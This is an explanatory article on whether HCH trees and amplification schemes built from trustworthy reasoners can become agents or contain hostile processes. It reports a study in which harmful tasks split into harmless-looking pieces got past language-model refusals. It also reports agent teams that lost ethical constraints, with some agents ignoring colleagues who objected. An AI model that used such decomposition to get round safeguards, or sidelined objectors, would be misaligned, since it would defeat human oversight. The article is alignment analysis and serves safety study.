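# Can trees of limited reasoners such as HCH become agents or contain hostile processes?

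## What are HCH, amplification and factored cognition?

HCH is an imaginary question-answering system in which a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people running them want. Developers usually train an AI system toward a measurable target, which a powerful system may reach in ways that nobody wanted. HCH is the idealized version of a different plan, which is to build a strong system by calling very many times on a limited reasoner whom people already have grounds to trust.

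The plan works only if a system made of trustworthy calls is itself trustworthy, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Even if each call is well-meant, enough of them might together form a single agent with its own aims. A process might also become established inside the system and pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

Paul Christiano (2018) defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that first appeared in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer Q if he had access to the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore ask the machine questions too, and another imitated Hugh, who also has the machine, answers them. Christiano proposed this as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what Hugh would conclude with all the time and help he could use,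 but said it had plenty of problems.

Nobody could build HCH as it stands, because it needs an unlimited number of copies of Hugh, and time has to stop for each copy while the copies below him work. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of systems with two important settings: which human is copied and how long each copy gets to think.

### One question, down the tree and back up

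HCH can be drawn as a tree. Each node is a call to one limited reasoner, who gets a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer. The root is the node that receives the user's question. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the non-profit research group Ought gives each human 15 minutes and uses the example question "What is 351 × 5019?"

Suppose the Hugh at the root finds 351 × 5019 too hard to do in his head. He asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. The first copy asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The second asks for 50 × 5019, gets back 250,950, adds one more 5019 and returns 255,969. The root adds the two numbers and tells the user 1,761,669. Everyone in the tree did only simple arithmetic, and the copy who worked out 3 × 5019 didn't know what the answer was for.

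The same pattern can handle harder problems. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver imagined a Hugh who has to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't, but he sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks other copies to prove them. The Hugh who receives A can't prove it either and asks for smaller lemmas. Eventually a Hugh gets a lemma he can prove directly, and he returns the proof to the copy who asked for it. A copy who is stuck can report that he made no progress, and the copy who asked him then tries another approach. The process is wasteful because copies in different branches don't communicate, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

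All this assumes that the questions get smaller as they pass down the tree. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, nobody in the tree ever works out an answer, and any reply is consistent with the definition "the machine says what Hugh would say". When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that unless the chain of questions ends somewhere, many different systems satisfy the definition of HCH for the same human, and some of them may be bad. He wrote that ruling out the bad ones takes separate work.

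Trees grow fast. If every node asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the root, the number of calls is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111.

A tree with b subquestions per node and d levels below the root has (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes. A commenter asked Christiano how hard a problem could be for a tree of ten levels, with ten queries per person and one day of thought each. That tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which amounts to about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with the extensions described below, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic. He objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. If Christiano is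 right, the tree as a whole could work out a theory that no person in it understands.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the version described so far, called weak HCH, a node can only ask questions and read answers. Each copy starts with no memory of earlier questions, sees one question and is gone once he has replied, so anything he worked out but left out of his answer is lost.

Strong HCH lets nodes hold longer exchanges and pass around references to other conversations. Ought describes one way to do this. When Hugh writes to a conversation labelled @1, he gets a reply and a new label, @2, which refers to the conversation as it now stands. He can follow up at @2, or return to @1 and ask something else as if the first exchange had not happened. He can also include either label in a message to a third copy, who can then ask his own questions in the same conversation. Similar labels, called pointers,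 can refer to a piece of text, and a node can pass a pointer on without reading the text.

In Ought's scheme, each label refers to a fixed snapshot, so two distant nodes with the same label cannot use it to leave each other notes. Ought chose this design because it keeps a node's job easy to state, which is to return whatever is most helpful to its caller. If nodes can change distant parts of the tree without going through their callers, it is less clear what a good node should do. Looser descriptions of strong HCH allow such changes by adding a shared memory that any node can read and write.

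Pointers make the tree far more capable. A weak tree cannot sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long to give to the root. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares the two versions formally by replacing the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input) and asking which problems the tree could then solve. In its construction, each node carries out one step of a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose memory is a long tape, and then passes the machine to the next node. In weak HCH the message has to contain the whole tape, so the proof covers only problems that a machine can solve with a tape of polynomial length, a class known as PSPACE. A follow-up post raised the bound to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. In strong HCH the tape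 is stored behind pointers and each node looks only at the spot it has to change, so the proof covers every problem that a computer can decide. The two versions differ in how much information can pass from one call to the next. These results assume perfect training and a tireless human, so they are limited evidence of what a real system could do.

This difference also matters for safety. In a weak tree, a plan can outlast a single node only if it fits in the text of a question or an answer, which another copy of Hugh will read. In a strong tree, the plan can be stored in a million-message conversation, behind a label that most nodes never open. A copy who keeps his memory that long looks more like a single long-lived thinker than one of many separate reasoners.

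The difference is still a matter of degree, because even in weak HCH a Hugh can write up his notes as a subquestion and ask the next copy to carry on from there. Ought lists this as a separate method, in which each person receives the problem, the previous partial answer and the number of calls left. A line of thought can therefore continue down a weak tree too, as long as each copy can write down what matters and the next can understand it in the time allowed.

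### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that limited reasoners can handle without seeing the whole. HCH relies on the assumption that thinking can be split this way, which is obvious for long multiplication but less obvious for judgement.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketched how the choice between two designs for a city's transit system might be broken into subquestions. The top question splits into which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness splits into which groups of riders each design serves badly, how many people will ride, and how often the service will fail. The ridership forecast splits again into an estimate of present use, a correction for measurement error, and an extrapolation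 of the trend. Questions at that level look small enough for an analyst to answer in an afternoon. When combining the answers, the human has to make value judgements, such as how to weigh reliability against cost, or disruption now against savings in thirty years.

Ambitious hopes for HCH depend on a strong assumption. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, states that assumption as follows: above some threshold of general ability, a person with similarly able assistants and unlimited time and memory can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. One reason for doubt is that some skills, such as translating between languages, seem to rest on a feel for patterns that the skilled person cannot explain, and it is hard to see what the subquestions would be. Christiano and colleagues needed a much weaker assumption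 for their own purposes. They argued that if ten copies working together do only ten per cent better than one, that is enough to train on. They also granted that for interesting problems, working on separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

### Amplification and distillation

A real system has to approximate HCH through training, and the usual proposal alternates two steps. Amplification lets a reasoner delegate to many copies of itself or of a model, which together form a more capable system. Distillation then trains one faster model to reproduce the amplified system's output. This model becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

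Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the current model, and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of the model. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁ from X. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer A. X then trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it can produce A directly from Q. To use less human time, they also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then does most of the human's work.

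At first X answers at random, and H has to ignore it. Some questions H can answer alone, and X learns those. Now H can lean on X for easy subquestions and so answers slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. One of the tasks in the paper shows the climb clearly. A permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the question is where an item x ends up after k shuffles, written σ^k(x). The rule for splitting the question is that 2k shuffles are k shuffles done twice:

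σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)),

with one extra shuffle at the end for odd numbers. Two or three shuffles need no help from X. Once X has learned those, Amplify^H(X) can manage four to seven, and when X has learned these as well, eight to fifteen come within reach. Two more rounds take it to 63. (In these experiments a short program played the part of H.)

HCH is the limit of this loop. Suppose X₀ is the model trained on the unaided human, and each X₍ₙ₊₁₎ is trained to reproduce Amplify^H(Xₙ). If every round of training were perfect, X₀ would answer like Hugh alone, X₁ like Hugh with one layer of Hughs beneath him, and Xₙ like a tree with n levels below the root. As n goes to infinity, this tree becomes HCH. In practice, training is never perfect, and the trained model has no tree inside it. Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers by its own procedure, which generally won't follow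 the decomposition that produced its training data.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero had a network that proposed moves and a slow search that used the network many times to find better ones. The network was then trained to predict the search's result directly, and the next search used the improved network. The comparison is limited because the rules of Go settle who has won, while amplification has no such outside standard. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the human splits questions and combines the replies. This makes the method attractive for questions such as what makes a good transit policy, where nobody can write down a scoring rule. OpenAI, where Christiano and his co-authors did this work, hoped the result would be a fully automated system that could handle highly composite tasks despite starting with no direct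 training signal for them.

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is another proposal for building strong AI from bounded parts. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a great many task-specific services, such as translation or circuit design, with no general agent in charge of them. Unlike HCH, which gets its power from calling copies of a single reasoner over and over, CAIS relies on having many different kinds of parts. The hope behind both proposals is that parts with narrow jobs can be useful together without forming a system that has plans.

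### Two questions about the tree

One of Cotra's conditions for the loop to be safe is that amplification must call the model many times "in a way that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimization". Nobody has proved that any scheme meets this condition. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu says that well-aligned agents who work together often behave, as a group, in ways one could call non-aligned. Zhu considered it an open question how to prevent this while making the group more capable.

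In this literature, a system is an agent if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it chooses its outputs for their effects on some goal. One sign of this is that the system switches to a different output when a change in circumstances means that output would serve the goal better. A chess program passes this test within its game, but a pocket calculator does not.

In these debates, a consequentialist is a process that selects its actions based on the results it expects. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. It overlaps heavily with "agent", but refers to how a process works inside rather than how a system looks from outside. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) argues that any system able to do hard tasks must be at least approximately consequentialist. If so, we should expect any tree worth building to contain consequentialists somewhere.

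Christiano wants every call to be corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative toward the people in charge, and open to correction by them. This requires more than good intentions. Zhu imagines someone who hands a job to a well-meaning assistant, who hands it to another, and so on for a hundred layers. The last assistant will probably serve a badly distorted version of what the first person wanted. A corrigible assistant is cautious about this distortion, and checks with whoever gave it the job when it is unsure what they would approve of.

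The tree as a whole could be an agent, and it could also contain a malign subcomputation, which is a process inside the tree that works toward aims the tree was not meant to serve. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat both as "the tree turning against us".

Suppose that in the transit example every Hugh privately considers which reply would do the city the most good, and gives that reply even when it differs from the plain answer to his question. The copies all mean well and want the same thing. But the tree as a whole now chooses its answers for their effects on the city, which is more than the user asked for. This makes the tree an agent, and searching its parts for an intruder would turn up nothing, because they all behave the same way.

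The Solomonoff prior is a pure, if exotic, example of the opposite case. It is an idealised method of prediction that runs every possible computer program and weighs up their outputs. The method has no goals and is about as far from an agent as a computation can be. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that some of the programs will nonetheless contain consequentialists, who have preferences about the world outside and good reason to slant the predictions that people there rely on. An HCH tree could be in the same position if one of its branches was asked to find a program that fits some data and ended up running one that contains consequentialists. The rest of the tree would answer questions as honestly as before, but one of the many sources it draws on would be corrupt.

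## If every reasoner in the tree is trustworthy, is the tree trustworthy?

The hopeful argument for HCH starts at the bottom of the tree. A Hugh with nobody below him is careful, wants to help whoever asked, and answers as well as he can alone. The Hugh one level up gets honest answers from these Hughs and combines them with the same care, so his answer should be honest and helpful too. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root. Copies of Hugh write every question and answer, so nothing else in the tree does any thinking. The final answer should therefore reflect Hugh's aim of helping the user.

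Small errors could add up from level to level, as in Zhu's chain of a hundred assistants. Christiano answers in *Corrigibility* (2017) that even a helper who knows only roughly what the user wants can tell that the user would like that rough idea to improve. Each level therefore has to preserve a willingness to accept correction, which is much easier than preserving an exact copy of someone's values. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam. Drift large enough to destroy corrigibility itself would still break the argument, which he says is not at all formal.

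Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reaches a similar hope by considering training. He uses "outer alignment" for the question of whether we would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. Perfect training in the amplification loop would produce HCH, so the question becomes whether HCH is aligned. Hubinger sees reason for optimism because HCH consists entirely of humans and the developers control what those humans do. Optimization power is the work of searching through possibilities for ones that do well by some standard, and the developers should be able to ensure that all of it comes from the humans. The other source he names is memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at getting passed on.

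Hubinger also thinks this gives imitation an advantage over training a model to win human approval. Perfect approval training would produce a tree in which people alternate with models that look for answers those people will rate highly, and people are easy to flatter and mislead. In HCH, we at least know what all the parts are. But he grants that a lot depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow, and that they might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose.

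### Good members, bad group

The simplest way for the tree to fail is for one copy of Hugh to misbehave. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million, Hugh might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion copies, about 1,100 would feel that urge.

This problem looks manageable. If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the result can be wrong only when at least two copies fail on the same question. If their failures are independent, that happens about three times in a trillion. Christiano calls the general technique reliability amplification and thinks it is probably possible. The technique doesn't help when the question itself causes the failure, because an argument that persuades one copy of Hugh to sabotage the tree will persuade every identical copy.

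Better copies would fix both problems. But Christiano concedes that a group may not be corrigible even if every member is, and he calls this an important open question. He names two sources of trouble and says there may be others.

One is selection among patterns that spread through the tree. Copies pass messages to one another, and some phrasings, habits of thought or ways of dividing a problem spread more than others. Over enough calls, the tree may select for the patterns that spread best, although no copy is trying to do that. Christiano worries that such patterns might eventually become powerful consequentialists, working toward results that nobody in the tree chose.

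The other is optimization that the group carries out by accident. In Christiano's two-step example, a node has to decide what to do for the user, so it asks one copy "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another copy "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible, and both copies answer honestly.

In the transit example, the first copy writes that the user wants short journeys, low costs and few breakdowns. The second looks for the plan that scores best on that description. If the description leaves out that the user also wants a say in which neighbourhoods lose their bus routes, the search won't account for that wish. It may favour a plan that settles the matter before anyone can object, because objections cause delays. A single Hugh who saw the whole task would probably have noticed the omission and asked.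 In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the alignment researcher William Saunders uses the same pair of questions as an example of a split that is not corrigible. The result, he writes, is an action optimized for an approximate model of the user's values, and that model could be wrong.

Christiano is more hopeful about selection than about accidental optimization. He thinks the methods for making individuals more reliable and harder to corrupt can probably be applied to groups too, though he finds this confusing and lacks the tools to analyse it. With accidental optimization, he says, the human must know which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible and avoid starting them, as well as being sensible. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but Christiano expects it to go well mainly because he expects theoretical progress on what incorrigibility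 is.

This is a large concession, because the argument from the bottom of the tree assumed only that each Hugh is careful and well-meaning. If Christiano is right, each Hugh also needs to understand a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

### Can good intentions reach what nobody understands?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, criticizes the same weakness in a different way in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who speaks only English follows rules for shuffling symbols and passes out notes in fluent Chinese. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky concludes instead that the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If the notes are restaurant orders,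 the man's own taste in food has no influence on what arrives.

Yudkowsky thinks good intentions work the same way. If many good people were trained to operate the parts of a Turing machine, and nobody kept track of the overall computation, their goodness would not carry over to whatever the machine was computing. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they thought it was right wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which symbols mattered. On this view, an agent's alignment applies to the things the agent understands.

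Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. Each copy in the tree lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can get no further than algebra by evening. He asks how a tree of such copies could invent the technique unless they were running some larger program without understanding it. If they were, none of them could tell whether the tree was using the technique for good or evil. The same concern applies to Christiano's guess that a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity.

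Christiano answers that he never meant to argue that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks specific optimization pressures make a system misaligned. He plans to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimization, and then repeat. He agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far thinking can be split up, and he would like to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differ.

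The reply is fair, but it means that the character of the people in the tree is no longer enough to support the conclusion. We also need to know that no way of splitting and recombining questions adds harmful optimization, and we can't learn that by interviewing Hugh.

Recent work on AI agents supports Yudkowsky's general point, though not his pessimism about HCH in particular. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. They call an agent unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class. Their result refutes the general rule that safe parts make a safe whole, but it doesn't show whether a tree of careful humans would be safe.

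Franco and Gershenson also describe an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, who gave language models harmful tasks either whole or cut into pieces that looked harmless individually. The models refused 88.3 to 96.4 per cent of the complete tasks. When independent sessions handled the pieces, the refusal rate was 5.5 to 16.6 per cent. These tasks were cut up to hide the harm, which nobody in HCH is supposed to do. But any node that sees only a small part of a problem can miss the harm for the same reason, and its willingness to refuse doesn't help if it can't tell that there is something to refuse.

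Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied groups in which no agent was hiding anything. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profit margins, and two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting jobs, the researchers scored ethics by how well a proposal kept to the principles Anthropic had trained the model on, and the single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, but it was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all the refusals.

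The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the job, and any constraint it didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics, and some stopped emailing the colleagues who had objected. An agent working alone had the whole problem in view and always reasoned explicitly about the ethics.

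An HCH node asked "which design costs more?" is in much the same position as the agent doing financial projections, but the comparison is loose. The teams had business targets and mixed roles, and their members were language models with flaws of their own. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of several recent studies of this kind establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Better models might therefore have made better teams, and Shen and colleagues found that they sometimes do. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost closed in the consulting jobs and in a software task about treating sepsis. In the other software task, recommending news articles from a collection that included fake ones, both the single agents and the teams improved, but the gap between them stayed as wide as before.

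### Bob, the table and the manual

If well-meaning reasoners aren't enough to make the tree trustworthy, people who trust HCH must be relying on something else. Saunders describes three ways to picture the human in the tree, each with its own grounds for trust.

He calls the first picture Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Someone hires Bob, who sees a single question in ordinary language, thinks for a short time, sends off subquestions and writes up an answer. The tree seems trustworthy because Bob means well, thinks in human concepts and writes messages that other people can read. One might hope this keeps the tree's reasoning within the range of ordinary human reasoning, where nasty surprises are less likely.

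The Lookup Table picture replaces Bob with a table. A team of AI safety researchers under Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each query, they write the subquestions to ask and some simple code to combine the replies. Each "human" in the tree is an entry in this table. The reasons for trust are the team's expertise, whatever they can prove about the table, and demonstrations that it works.

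Bob returns in the Overseer's Manual picture. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split up questions in a corrigible way, and Bob studies and applies its rules while the team monitors his work. The team has run many experiments on people like Bob, so they know how he tends to behave. In effect, Bob is a compressed version of the table. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could write out the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but we can train a person to translate any of them correctly. We trust the tree because of the team's preparation, which includes their understanding of Bob.

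The Lookup Table follows from one of the proposed defences against corruption, which allows each node only very small inputs. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calculates that 100 million possible inputs correspond to roughly ten words of typical English. With so few inputs, one could record what the human does with each of them and then replace the human with the table. If no number of copies of the table could do a task, humans limited to those inputs couldn't do it either.

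Saunders finds the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete. He grants that a tree of Bobs might be safer than a computation with no humans in it, but he would find it hard to trust that the tree could keep growing without problems such as handing control to an unsafe computational process, deliberately or by accident. Nobody in this picture has thought about that danger in advance. Bob has a few minutes and one question, and he hasn't been warned that "what behavior is best according to those values?" is dangerous to ask. In the other two pictures, Alice's team has at least had the chance to discover this and make a rule against it. Saunders leaves open how much of that work would be necessary.

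One attraction of Christiano's scheme had been that a system that learned to reason in ways humans endorse might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. Daniel Dewey had contrasted it with more formal research, where researchers have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build anything. In the comments on Saunders's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, pointed out that this advantage may be lost. If Bob only decompresses Alice's table, he asked, aren't we back to relying on researchers to foresee every critical problem?

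"Yeah, to some extent," Saunders replied. With the table, the team needs a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. With the manual, Bob can still contribute some judgement, for example by noticing a typo in a question and answering what the writer meant, though small inputs leave him little to notice. Saunders also saw a difference from formal research in the size of the table. A team can make the table safer by adding entries, such as a version of every question with typos in it, or a thousand sanity checks that flag when something has gone wrong. He concluded that the problem might be easier than the formal one but was still tricky.

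Another commenter said that the table and the manual sounded a lot like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand, and that HCH therefore didn't explain much about how to specify a safe system. Saunders answered that HCH might make a safe system easier to specify, though he found this hard to argue rigorously.

A manual also may not be able to contain what makes Bob trustworthy. People know more than they can write down, as the example of translation shows. Wei Dai suspects that being helpful depends partly on this kind of knowledge, which people use to interpret ambiguous requests and sense what the asker would object to. Rules for small questions might leave it out, resulting in an overseer who takes everything too literally.

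Hubinger's case for HCH also needs a manual, if only a short one. He said that developers can control what the humans do, and one instruction he had in mind was not to run arbitrary Turing machines, which would rule out Yudkowsky's scenario. A commenter objected that his argument relied heavily on this instruction, since human society is also just a bunch of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide on. Another pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if everyone is told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. So calling HCH aligned means little without specifying how capable the tree has to be.

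Hubinger accepted this and said his actual view was that a tree of carefully instructed humans is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. Saunders, in the same discussion, thought it could take much more alignment work to find restrictions that still allow a highly capable tree. He worried that many problems can't be solved just by splitting them into parts. For those, the tree would have to search for whatever answer its members approve of most, which would bring back the old dangers.

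## Is a large HCH tree itself an agent?

Rules for the people in the tree are useful only if somebody knows what the rules should prevent. One thing they might need to prevent is the tree as a whole becoming an agent. Whether HCH is an agent depends on which version we mean and what we ask it, and three tests help to distinguish the cases.

The behaviour test comes directly from the definition of an agent. A system passes if a goal predicts its outputs better than any simpler description does. A calculator fails because "it does the sum you type in" predicts its outputs just as well as the goal of displaying correct sums, and assumes less.

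The structure test is whether anything in the system represents a goal and compares plans by it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts a system as goal-directed if it searches over actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of goodness, with some odd exceptions, such as a system that scores actions by whether they begin with the letter A. A system can fail this test and still be an agent. Many people pursue goals even though their brains have no built-in goal that they consult to choose each action.

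A system passes the persistence test if its aim lasts beyond one question. A car's navigation system passes the other two tests in a small way, because it suggests a new route when traffic builds up on the old one and finds that route by comparing travel times. It fails the persistence test because its aim ends when the driver arrives.

Testing Hugh alone isn't enough, because the tree's conclusions also depend on how it combines answers. Suppose three copies of Hugh agree that the city should close a bus line only if the closure saves money and is fair to riders. One copy thinks the closure meets both conditions, another thinks it saves money but is unfair, and the third thinks it is fair but saves nothing. Two of the three therefore oppose it. But a node that takes a majority vote on each condition concludes that the closure saves money and is fair, and so recommends it. The philosophers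 Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that a group can hold attitudes that don't simply mirror those of its members. Still, copies of one man share values and understand each other well, so Hugh is a better guide to his tree than one employee is to a company.

### One factual question

When weak HCH is asked "What is 351 × 5019?", we can predict every message in the tree by assuming that each Hugh does the sum he is asked to do. Suppose the user will use the result to set bus fares, and a smaller number would be better for poor riders. The answer stays the same, because no copy of Hugh knows about the fares or has any reason to ask. On this question, the tree fails the behaviour test, as a calculator does.

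The structure test is less clear. No message contains a goal beyond getting the sum right, but every node contains a person who has goals and constantly compares plans. Even when it does arithmetic, a tree of Hughs doesn't fit the well-known picture of AI as a tool that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes and argues against. In that picture, the system has no motivations and, like Google Maps, scores the possibilities and displays its conclusions. The Hughs have many motivations that the arithmetic gives them no occasion to act on.

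HCH has to respond as Hugh would to questions that the real Hugh has never faced, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that without weighing the options much as he would. This is a reason to doubt that these goals are only borrowed, even though HCH is defined as an imitation of a human. If they were, HCH wouldn't be goal-directed by the standard in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which excludes a system that only appears goal-directed because it is looking at some other agent.

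A weak tree also has nowhere to store an aim, since each copy is gone once he has replied. Plans therefore don't last from one question to the next. An aim can still persist in HCH without any memory, because every new call copies the same man, with the same values. Two copies who never exchange a message will both want to protect the same things.

A large HCH tree may behave unlike Hugh even if it shares his values, because what people try to do depends on what they are able to do. Someone who has never tried to influence an election might try if they had a trillion dollars. The Hugh at the root of a large tree has an enormous workforce, so he may adopt goals that never occurred to him when he worked alone.

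### A conversation that lasts

Suppose the city gives strong HCH the whole job of designing its transit system. One node starts a conversation and records in it what the city hopes to achieve. Other nodes receive the conversation's label, compare designs against the record and drop those that no longer fit. The tree passes the structure test because it holds a written goal and compares plans against it. It passes the behaviour test because an observer could use the goal to predict which questions the nodes will ask next. So far, though, the goal is the one the city gave it.

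Each label in Ought's scheme refers to a fixed snapshot, so an unwanted aim that forms between @1 and @2 lasts only while someone holds @2 or a later label. A caller who becomes suspicious can go back to @1. If nobody keeps any labels after the root replies, every conversation ends at that point.

But humans don't work this way, as Ought concedes, because a person can't return to the state he was in before a conversation. An aim would therefore have more ways to persist in a real system built from people, or from models that keep their memories, than in the ideal version.

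Long conversations also make it easier for the human to stop managing the work. Suppose that during the training loop Hugh gets an assistant that is already more capable than he is and remembers their exchange. He could keep writing "please go on" until the assistant finishes. One commentator on amplification asked why such a system would need a human at all. The system would pass all three tests for as long as the conversation lasted, and most of the agency would belong to the assistant rather than to Hugh, whose judgement was supposed to make the system safe.

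### "What should be done next?"

Even weak HCH can pass every test if the user keeps asking for instructions. Suppose the transit authority gives the tree a report on the network each morning, asks "What should be done next?", and does whatever it recommends. On Tuesday the council blocks a new tram line, so on Wednesday the tree recommends a bus lane on the same route. We could predict this switch by assuming that the tree's goal is a better network. To answer, the root has to compare possible actions by some standard. The tree remembers nothing from Tuesday, but the half-built tram stops are still there and Wednesday's report mentions them.

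The people in this tree are the same ones who did the multiplication. The differences are that they get a new question, and that an authority keeps asking it and obeys the answers. If we look only at the tree, we see a series of separate answers, but the tree and the authority together form a system that pursues a goal for years. People who argue about whether "HCH" is an agent without saying whether they include the authority may therefore disagree only about where to draw the boundary.

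A system can pursue a distant goal while choosing only one step at a time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, chooses only its next move, but it searches so thoroughly before each choice that its moves together lead to a win. Christiano proposed a similar design for AI in general. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a machine called Arthur takes whichever action a person called Hugh would rate most highly, and Hugh can use powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time to decide on his ratings. Arthur needs no long-term goal of his own, but according to the article, his behaviour should still have the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations. This suggests that it would also have much of the agency.

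That needn't make Arthur dangerous. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes the hope that such a system wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to, but warns that achieving this is much harder than it sounds. It also separates the goal of building such agents from amplification and distillation, a proposed way to build them. One can therefore find Arthur's design attractive and still doubt that a tree of Hughs is the way to build him.

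A single request can be enough to start a routine of consulting HCH every day. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI whose only job is to find the best plan for some goal within its controller's resources. Those resources include money, energy, social power and the AI itself, which may be the most useful of them, so the best plan will probably use the AI. If the transit authority asks HCH once for the best way to improve the network, an honest Hugh may notice that HCH is a very good source of advice and recommend that the authority ask it every morning. He doesn't need to be ambitious to recommend this, since it may be good advice. But the argument applies to requests for plans, and gives no reason to expect such a recommendation in reply to a question about multiplication.

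### Two harmless questions make a maximiser

Christiano's pair of subquestions, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?", produces a goal-seeking process with no long conversation and no repeated requests. We can treat the first copy's description of the user's values as a score U(a) for each possible action a. If the second copy does the job well, he returns

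a* = the action with the highest U(a) among all those he considered.

A description of someone's values and a search together make a maximiser, a process that picks whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. Neither is a maximiser alone, because the description doesn't choose anything and the search needs a standard to compare options. The combination passes the structure test, since the goal is explicitly written in one message and the options are compared in the next call. It also passes the behaviour test, because changing the description changes the recommended action.

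In weak HCH it fails the persistence test, because both copies are gone as soon as they answer. A process can still do harm without persisting, because its plan's effects last once somebody carries out the plan.

The amount of harm depends on the errors in the description and on how widely the second copy searches. Let V be the true value of a plan to the user, and write U = V + E, where E is the error in the description. Suppose V and E vary independently across plans and have normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Then, on average, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage over a typical plan is error. With 10 plans to choose from, the winner looks about 2.2 standard deviations of V better than average and is really 1.1 better. With 1,000 plans, it looks about 4.6 better and is really 2.3 better, so the user still gains from the wider search, but by less than expected.

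The result is worse if the description is accurate for almost every plan but badly wrong for a few, such as the transit plan that heads off objections. If it is badly wrong for one plan in 100,000, a search through ten plans will almost certainly find no such plan, while a search through a million will probably find several and rank them at the top. HCH is supposed to make very large searches possible, so this failure becomes more likely the more diligently the copies search.

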